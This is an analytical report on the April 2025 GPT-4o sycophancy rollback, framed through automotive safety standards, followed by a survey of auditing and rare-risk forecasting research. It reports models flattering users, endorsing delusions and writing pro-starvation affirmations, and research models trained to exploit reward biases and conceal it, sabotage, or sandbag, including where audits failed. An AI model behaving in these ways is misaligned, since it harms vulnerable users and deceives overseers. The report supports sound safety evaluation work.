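OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or question them.

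Some of the results were only silly. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report. Their article is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Other results were more worrying. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

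Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The restored version dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the late March update was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

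### Several rewards added together

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave). The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

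Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first account, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's accounts do not give the weights or describe a test with one change removed, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

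Invented figures show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the combined reward scores a flattering answer 0.15 points below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.1 points. The candid answer still leads by 0.05 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.15 after all three. If both answers were equally likely before training and the KL penalty weight τ is 0.1, the best policy gives the flattering answer 38% of the time after one change and 82% of the time after three. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it needs a test that can detect flattery in the combined model.

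### Good test results and uneasy testers

The release process included no such test. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

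The two sources differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had identified the problem before release. In both accounts, managers chose the favourable numbers over the testers' judgement, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

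The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the disagreement. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update also used as a training reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in training and again in the test.

### A SOTIF analysis of the update

The following analysis is this report's own and uses facts that OpenAI did not have in April 2025. It takes the intended function from OpenAI's first account, which said that ChatGPT should help people explore ideas, make decisions and imagine possibilities, with a default personality that is useful, supportive and respectful.

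The hazardous behaviours are endorsing a delusion, encouraging a dangerous plan such as stopping necessary medication, and strengthening a user's impulse to harm themselves or others. A hazardous event occurs when the user could act on the answer. Flattering a healthy person who is joking about cereal is not a hazardous event, just as braking for no reason on an empty road is not.

The functional insufficiency is a combined reward that gave too much credit for pleasing the user. For the trained model, this is an insufficiency of specification. For OpenAI as a whole, that label fits less clearly, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The reward departed from that requirement, and because the requirement was written down, a reviewer could have compared the two.

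The reward may not explain all of the behaviour, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

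These results concern how sycophancy first develops, whereas OpenAI had to explain a sudden increase between two versions of a model. New post-training is a likely cause of such an increase, even if much of the tendency was already there. But Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that a better reward alone might leave much of the sycophancy, and that engineers should also look for the insufficiency in the example answers.

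Candidate triggering conditions include acute distress, a request for validation, a grandiose or paranoid belief, and a plan the user has already decided on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) offer a more systematic list in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their test set of 3,298 messages uses seven tactics: emotional pressure, claims of social authority, rhetorical framing, situational constraints, flattery, hostility and persistence. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

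The tactics are hard to separate. Two automated judges, which were not told which tactic each message was meant to contain, both detected the intended tactic in 76% of sampled messages but agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23%. A test engineer can sample all seven tactics but should not expect to isolate the one that caused a bad answer.

Memory is another plausible trigger. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long neutral text reduced it slightly. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

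### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates hazardous events on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injury, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injury. Exposure runs from E0 to E4. A situation that takes up less than 1% of driving time can be rated E2, and one that takes up more than 10% can be rated E4. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, where fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. Under ISO 21448, engineers use severity and controllability to decide which hazards need further analysis.

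The ratings below are rough judgements for a chatbot.

| Behaviour | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | Up to S3 | E2 averaged over users; E4 for a person with a lasting delusion | C3 |
| Encourages self-starvation | Up to S3 | E2 averaged over users; E4 during an illness | C3 |
| Sides with a user who caused a quarrel | S0 | Perhaps E3 | Unclear |
| Praises a hopeless business plan | S0 | Perhaps E3 | C1 |

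The S3 ratings rest on cases from all of 2025, although the April update was in use for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that severe harm is possible, but not how much of it sycophancy caused.

Exposure is the hardest of the three to rate. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Averaged over all users, that looks like E2. But a driver meets fog only occasionally, while a person with a persistent delusion may bring it to every conversation, so exposure for that person looks like E4. With S3 and C3, ISO 26262 assigns integrity level B to E2 and level D, the most demanding, to E4, so the result depends on whether exposure is averaged over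 all users or rated for the people at risk.

Controllability assumes that the person in danger notices the problem and wants to avoid it. A driver whose car swerves will normally try to steer back, but a user has less reason to resist when the model supports their mistaken belief. The distress that triggered the answer may also weaken their judgement.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern with three experiments involving 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Telling participants that an answer came from an AI did not protect them. The experiments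 measured intentions after a single interaction, so they don't show how people behave weeks later.

Ordinary decisions seem easier to control. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants tasks such as investing money and forecasting share prices. Their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. A version made more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI advice to drive people apart.

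Users apparently got useful information from slanted advice. This supports a lenient controllability rating for investment choices, but the study did not test people in a mental health crisis.

Severity ratings also leave out widespread minor harm. Car engineers count only physical injury, so a damaged friendship is rated S0 and analyzed no further. If 1 in 1,000 of 500 million weekly users decided against an apology they owed on the chatbot's advice, that would be 500,000 people a week. A company could define harm more broadly, but it would then have to decide how many damaged friendships equal one injury.

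### Users as both trigger and trainer

ChatGPT users can influence how the next version of the model behaves, whereas a driver who sees a confusing road sign does not teach the next version of the car to brake for it. A user who asks for validation may reward it with a thumbs-up, and if OpenAI trains on that rating, the next version is more likely to offer validation to everyone.

The users who rate the most answers may also be unrepresentative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. If 1 user in 100 rated 20 times as many answers as each of the others, that user would supply about 17% of the ratings. Counting each user equally would reduce this imbalance, but it would not help if most users also prefer flattery.

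The evidence on that preference is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
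| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference is weak, and often strongest when the user is right and agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

Optimisation can give a weak preference a large effect. When two answers in HH-RLHF differ in agreeableness, raters prefer the agreeable one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.35 points in a reward model. If both kinds of answer are equally likely at first, the best policy gives the agreeable one about 85% of the time with τ = 0.2 and 97% with τ = 0.1. In Community Alignment, raters prefer the agreeable answer about 52.5% of the time, and the policy gives it about 62% of the time with τ = 0.2. The calculation assumes a reward model that learns one average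 preference and cannot distinguish justified from unjustified agreement. A better reward model would reduce the problem, unless raters also prefer unjustified agreement.

When users made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The overall margin was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes ones. These voters judge answers in their own conversations, so they resemble ChatGPT users more closely than the other annotators do. In Community Alignment, the margin for mistaken moral claims was −2.3 points, which suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters a lot.

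Cheng and colleagues' participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reported that participants rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that extra sycophancy made their chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. The results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic model more sycophantic. Users may like roughly the amount of flattery they now get and not want more.

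Developers can use judgements from people other than the user being flattered. Cheng and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the community had judged that the poster behaved badly, 11 AI models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Developers could use such verdicts as a reward or an acceptance criterion, though they mainly reflect the norms of one online community. OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if users later recognise that the advice was bad.

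### Which steps would have caught it

| SOTIF step | Application to the update | Likely value before release |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards (Clause 6) | List unjustified agreement and the harm it could cause | High |
| Look for insufficiencies (Clause 7) | Check whether thumbs data rank flattery above candour | Fairly high |
| Test known scenarios (Clause 10) | Compare the old and new versions on a sycophancy test | High |
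| Search for unknown scenarios (Clause 11) | Run a larger A/B test | Low with the same measures |
| Decide on release (Clause 12) | Require an answer to the testers' doubts | Depends on their authority |
| Monitor in use (Clause 13) | Look for distress and delusions in conversations | None for this release, but useful for earlier versions |

A sycophancy test is the strongest candidate, and suggesting one takes little hindsight. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI was already developing its own. In SOTIF terms, sycophancy was in Area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, so OpenAI needed to finish its test and make release depend on the result, not find a method for discovering unknown hazards.

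Targeted tests also need far fewer conversations than ordinary use to expose a failure. Suppose a model endorses 5% of the delusions users describe. In 100 test conversations that each contain a delusion, the chance of at least one endorsement is over 99%. If only 0.07% of ordinary users describe a delusion, an A/B test would need about 29,000 users to produce one endorsement on average, and someone would still have to notice it.

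Reviewing the new reward signal would probably have helped too. Knox and colleagues' preference check needs only a pair of outcomes that people can rank, such as a candid answer and a flattering answer to someone with a bad plan. OpenAI could have looked up which kind of answer earned more thumbs-ups. The check would have shown which way the signal erred, but not whether the remaining rewards were strong enough to outweigh the error.

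Other steps look more useful in hindsight than they would have looked in April 2025. Engineers could hardly have predicted that changes to memory, data and feedback would interact the way they did. They might have listed distress as a trigger without thinking of a request for affirmations about hunger. A severity rating might not have settled the release decision, because OpenAI had little data on how often its users were in crisis.

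Monitoring quickly caught flattery that users found ridiculous, because they complained at once, but it was less effective when users believed the flattery. In March, before the update, Altman and other executives received emails from users who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A field-monitoring process that treated those emails as possible hazardous events might have led the company to examine the March version before training its successor.

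### Results of the later changes

OpenAI promised to make behaviour problems a reason to block a release and to add sycophancy tests to its process. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it also made a score for sycophancy part of the reward used in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

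Training on a sycophancy score could teach a model to satisfy the grader without becoming more candid. The grader can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

Independent tests suggest a real but incomplete improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, including flattery and support for delusions. But GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user.

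The same study found that such measurements can change with the interface and the date of the test. Researchers usually test models through the API, an interface for software developers, because it is cheaper than typing into the chat window. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. One API model's behaviour reversed completely between tests two months apart. A test through the API may be poor evidence about the product people use, even when both have the same name.

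Benchmarks also measure different kinds of sycophancy. SycEval challenges a model's answer and records whether the model changes it. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), one such study found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but models abandoned a correct answer in only 14.7%. ELEPHANT tests whether a model protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. A developer that optimises for one benchmark could easily miss the kind of sycophancy the other measures.

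OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Commercial pressure had continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Models across the wider market do not seem to have become more sycophantic, though. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend.

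In August 2026 OpenAI again had to weigh poor results in offline tests against reassuring results from users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that month's update, reports that in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of answers that complied with company policy fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the update because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the results differed. This was a better reason than the one in April 2025, because the online experiments measured undesirable answers as well as what users liked. But the users most at risk are rare, so an online experiment could fail to detect an increase that the simulated conversations were designed to reveal.

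## Three ways of searching for unknown flaws in language models

OpenAI knew about sycophancy before it released the April 2025 update, so one finished test might have been enough. ISO 21448 also asks engineers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. Finding many of these scenarios does not guarantee that the risk has fallen much. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that the size of each area in ISO's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk.

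Three experiments from 2025 attempted a similar search for unknown flaws in language models. One tested whether people could find a planted flaw, a second looked for conflicts in a model's written rules, and a third predicted rare behaviour from small tests.

### A blind audit of a model with a planted flaw

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the nearest thing to a controlled test of methods for finding reward flaws. They trained a model to exploit errors in RLHF reward models and hide that it was doing so, then gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it.

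In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. In both versions, the model first learned from synthetic documents that reward models have 52 biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Further training encouraged it to act on these biases. One supposed bias was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that RLHF might have flaws, so concealing such flaws was itself a way to get better scores. A last round of training strengthened this concealment.

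In the replication, the model also exploited five biases that the researchers had left out of the further training, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. A developer who noticed the decimal places and trained them away would probably have left that aim intact.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send the model prompts and read the answers. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They also looked for prompts that got around the concealment.

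One technique makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Marks and colleagues found that this revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Another makes the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, which revealed such information in 11.4% of samples. An auditor who draws 100 samples has about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing sample with the first technique and is almost certain to get one with the second.

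Neither technique worked on the replicated model once it had learned concealment. Sparse autoencoders looked more promising because one component was active when the model exploited several biases. But that component also responds to ordinary technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind audit to test whether a team would understand it.

### Repeating the audit with software agents

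Four teams are too few to compare methods reliably, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Anthropic therefore built language-model agents to act as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same audit in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. The researchers had used this audit while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

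Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into four models, using a different method for each, so that every model has one hidden behaviour. Examples include agreeing with users' mistakes and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An agent chats with a model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

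| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The first two techniques helped only when another model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

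The range of prompts in an audit corresponds to scenario coverage in automotive safety. Petri's transcripts came from 106 starting instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The extra scenarios helped agents with these transcripts detect models that agreed with users' mistakes, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But the scenarios distracted the agents from an unusually strong concern for animal welfare, which they found in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat.

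Auditors can also miss a flaw that their transcripts already show. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, although individual transcripts contained clear evidence against all three. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.08, so a developer who looks at averages will probably miss the problem.

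These saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a different set of models that had learned to hide their abilities. Auditors correctly classified only two of five, even when they could train the models themselves.

Planted flaws can help estimate how many real ones remain undiscovered. In the earlier study, another of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Suppose the same search finds 21 real flaws in a new model. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the model has about 30, of which about nine remain undiscovered.

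The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest training method to 22.2% for the hardest. 21 discoveries would imply about 41 flaws in total at the first rate and about 95 at the second. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely in training. An estimate based on planted flaws is therefore likely to be too low.

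### Looking for conflicts in written principles

Developers also write documents that describe how a model should behave and use them to produce training signals, so a flaw in a document can become a flaw in the reward. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such flaws by generating situations in which two good principles conflict.

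The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a question that forces a choice between the two values. In one question, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They also generated two more versions of each question, one leaning towards each value. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 questions.

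Twelve models from four companies answered the questions. Another model scored each answer on two values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. Their threshold was 1.5, the standard deviation when six models score 2 and six score 5. More than 70,000 questions produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

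They tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to see whether disagreement points to flaws in a specification. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. In the table, an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or could not tell.

| | Random questions | High disagreement, all 12 models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
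|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative because when five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the specification may contain a conflict that leaves no acceptable answer. One such conflict was between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

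No one knows how often the flags were right, because people did not check a representative sample of them. Five models can all fail because they are badly trained, even if the specification is sound. The figures are also uncertain because the judges disagreed with each other. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. For the questions with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. Disagreement on a question is therefore a good reason for people to examine it, but weak evidence of a flaw.

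It also misses flaws that the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from across the range of opinion. A rough calculation suggests that many such cases went unflagged. If all five models fail on 1.1% of 410,000 questions, they fail together on about 4,500. In the set of 26,295 questions with high disagreement among OpenAI models, the rate is 5.1%, or only about 1,300 questions. Part of the difference is because the researchers had removed near-duplicates from the smaller set.

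Scenario coverage comes from the list of values, which allows about 5.5 million pairs. The researchers sampled fewer than 3% of these, and safety filters blocked many of the most dangerous questions. Sampling more pairs at random can't reveal a problem that involves no value on the list.

### Checking the rules directly

Companies can also use disagreement between judges. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which several models apply the same written rules to real conversations, and people then revise the rules on which the models disagree. The models must come from different companies, because models from the same family share biases and may agree even when a rule is ambiguous.

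Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, skip the models' behaviour and examine the text of the Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules, each with a condition *P* under which it applies and a requirement *Q*. Two rules with the same authority are inconsistent if some situation *s* exists for which

$$P_1(s)\land P_2(s)\land\text{no response satisfies both }Q_1(s)\text{ and }Q_2(s)$$

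A language model looks for situations in which two rules in the document conflict. It must describe one, explain why both rules apply, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. In one example, a user asks for explanatory comments in code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in return. One rule requires the model answering the user to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs.

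The method flagged 13 inconsistencies, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand, at a cost of $11.12 each. The human-checked success rate was therefore 38.5%, a measure that Zhang and colleagues' study lacks, although with only 13 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 68%. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing all five internally.

Coverage is easier to measure here because the number of rules is finite. Rules with the same authority form about 27,600 pairs. Xie and colleagues sorted the rules into 32 groups of at most 26, which contain at most 10,400 pairs. The model therefore directly compared at most 38% of the pairs. Most of the remaining pairs probably concern unrelated behaviour, but the study does not prove that they are all consistent.

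### The same search on the road

Pairing principles could work for cars too. Waymo's rules about keeping out of the way of priority vehicles and staying stopped for school buses were each reasonable. A program that paired them might well have produced a scenario in which a car appears to block a stopped school bus, the situation behind the recall. It would not have found the pedestrian that Salem and colleagues describe, because the flaw there was a gap in the specification rather than a conflict between rules. The pedestrian steps into the road too far from the crossing for any rule to require a stop.

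Zhang and colleagues' method might reveal a similar gap in a chatbot's rules, since models without guidance may behave differently. Xie and colleagues' method would not, because it needs two rules that both apply.

Engineers working on automated driving have two advantages in such a search. A car's operational design domain limits the scenarios they must cover, whereas a chatbot's users can ask about anything. A simulator can also show that a car has hit someone regardless of its specification, but Zhang and colleagues' judges had to assess answers against the same document whose flaws the researchers were looking for. However, a chatbot question takes much less computation to generate and run than a detailed traffic simulation, so researchers can try hundreds of thousands.

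### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that some risks in cars may come from so many different triggers that finding them individually is hopeless. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in a million hours. Fixing five triggering conditions halves the risk if ten equally common conditions cause all such events, but barely reduces it if 100,000 do.

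*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total risk without finding each trigger. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses in a test may still have a small chance of producing something harmful. Jones and colleagues use this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. By the rule for event-free driving hours, 1,000 harmless answers support only an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

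Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate *C* and *k* from the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then extend the line to larger *n*. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The left side of the equation has shrunk by a third, and it shrinks by another third each time *n* grows tenfold.

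| Queries | Chance of harm from the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A small error in the slope changes the result a lot at this distance. If the left side shrank by a quarter each time instead of a third, the last figure would be 1 in 49.

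The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for much larger numbers of queries, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a prediction was off by a factor of ten.

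| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers predicted results for 90,000 queries from 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

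Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but does not count other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The researchers also generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in different fields and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The extreme-value method predicted the share of system prompts that would lead to a bad choice with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal method. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions and forecast the worst system prompt, the two methods did about equally well.

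This experiment comes closest of the three to quantifying what a test has not found. The method covers only behaviours that somebody has already named, so it can measure the risk from unknown triggers but can't discover an unknown hazard. It also assumes that users' queries will resemble the test queries, so the developer must get scenario coverage right before forecasting. Users who invent a new way around a model's safeguards would invalidate the forecast. Jones and colleagues tested increases in query volume of at most a thousandfold, while popular models answer billions of queries a day.

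### Better sampling and replayed conversations

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability takes many samples, and Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a shortcut. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by altering a model's internal activity to create a less safe version. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in a million. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts as 1/100,000 of an answer. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 harmful answers, enough to estimate a probability that would otherwise require millions of samples.

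*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does much the same with questions instead of answers, by concentrating on types of question that a model tends to get wrong. It measured error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. The method keeps the worst tenth of a sample of prompts, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats. With 100 prompts per step, four steps reach the worst 1 in 10,000. If 30 of the next 100 prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.3 × 1/10,000, or 3 in 100,000. This takes about 500 prompts, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 33,000 on average to find one case.

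Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for extremely long answers, and most of them for endless repetition too. Their prompts were strings of word fragments drawn from a probability distribution, and the estimates changed considerably depending on which distribution they used. They say the results are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

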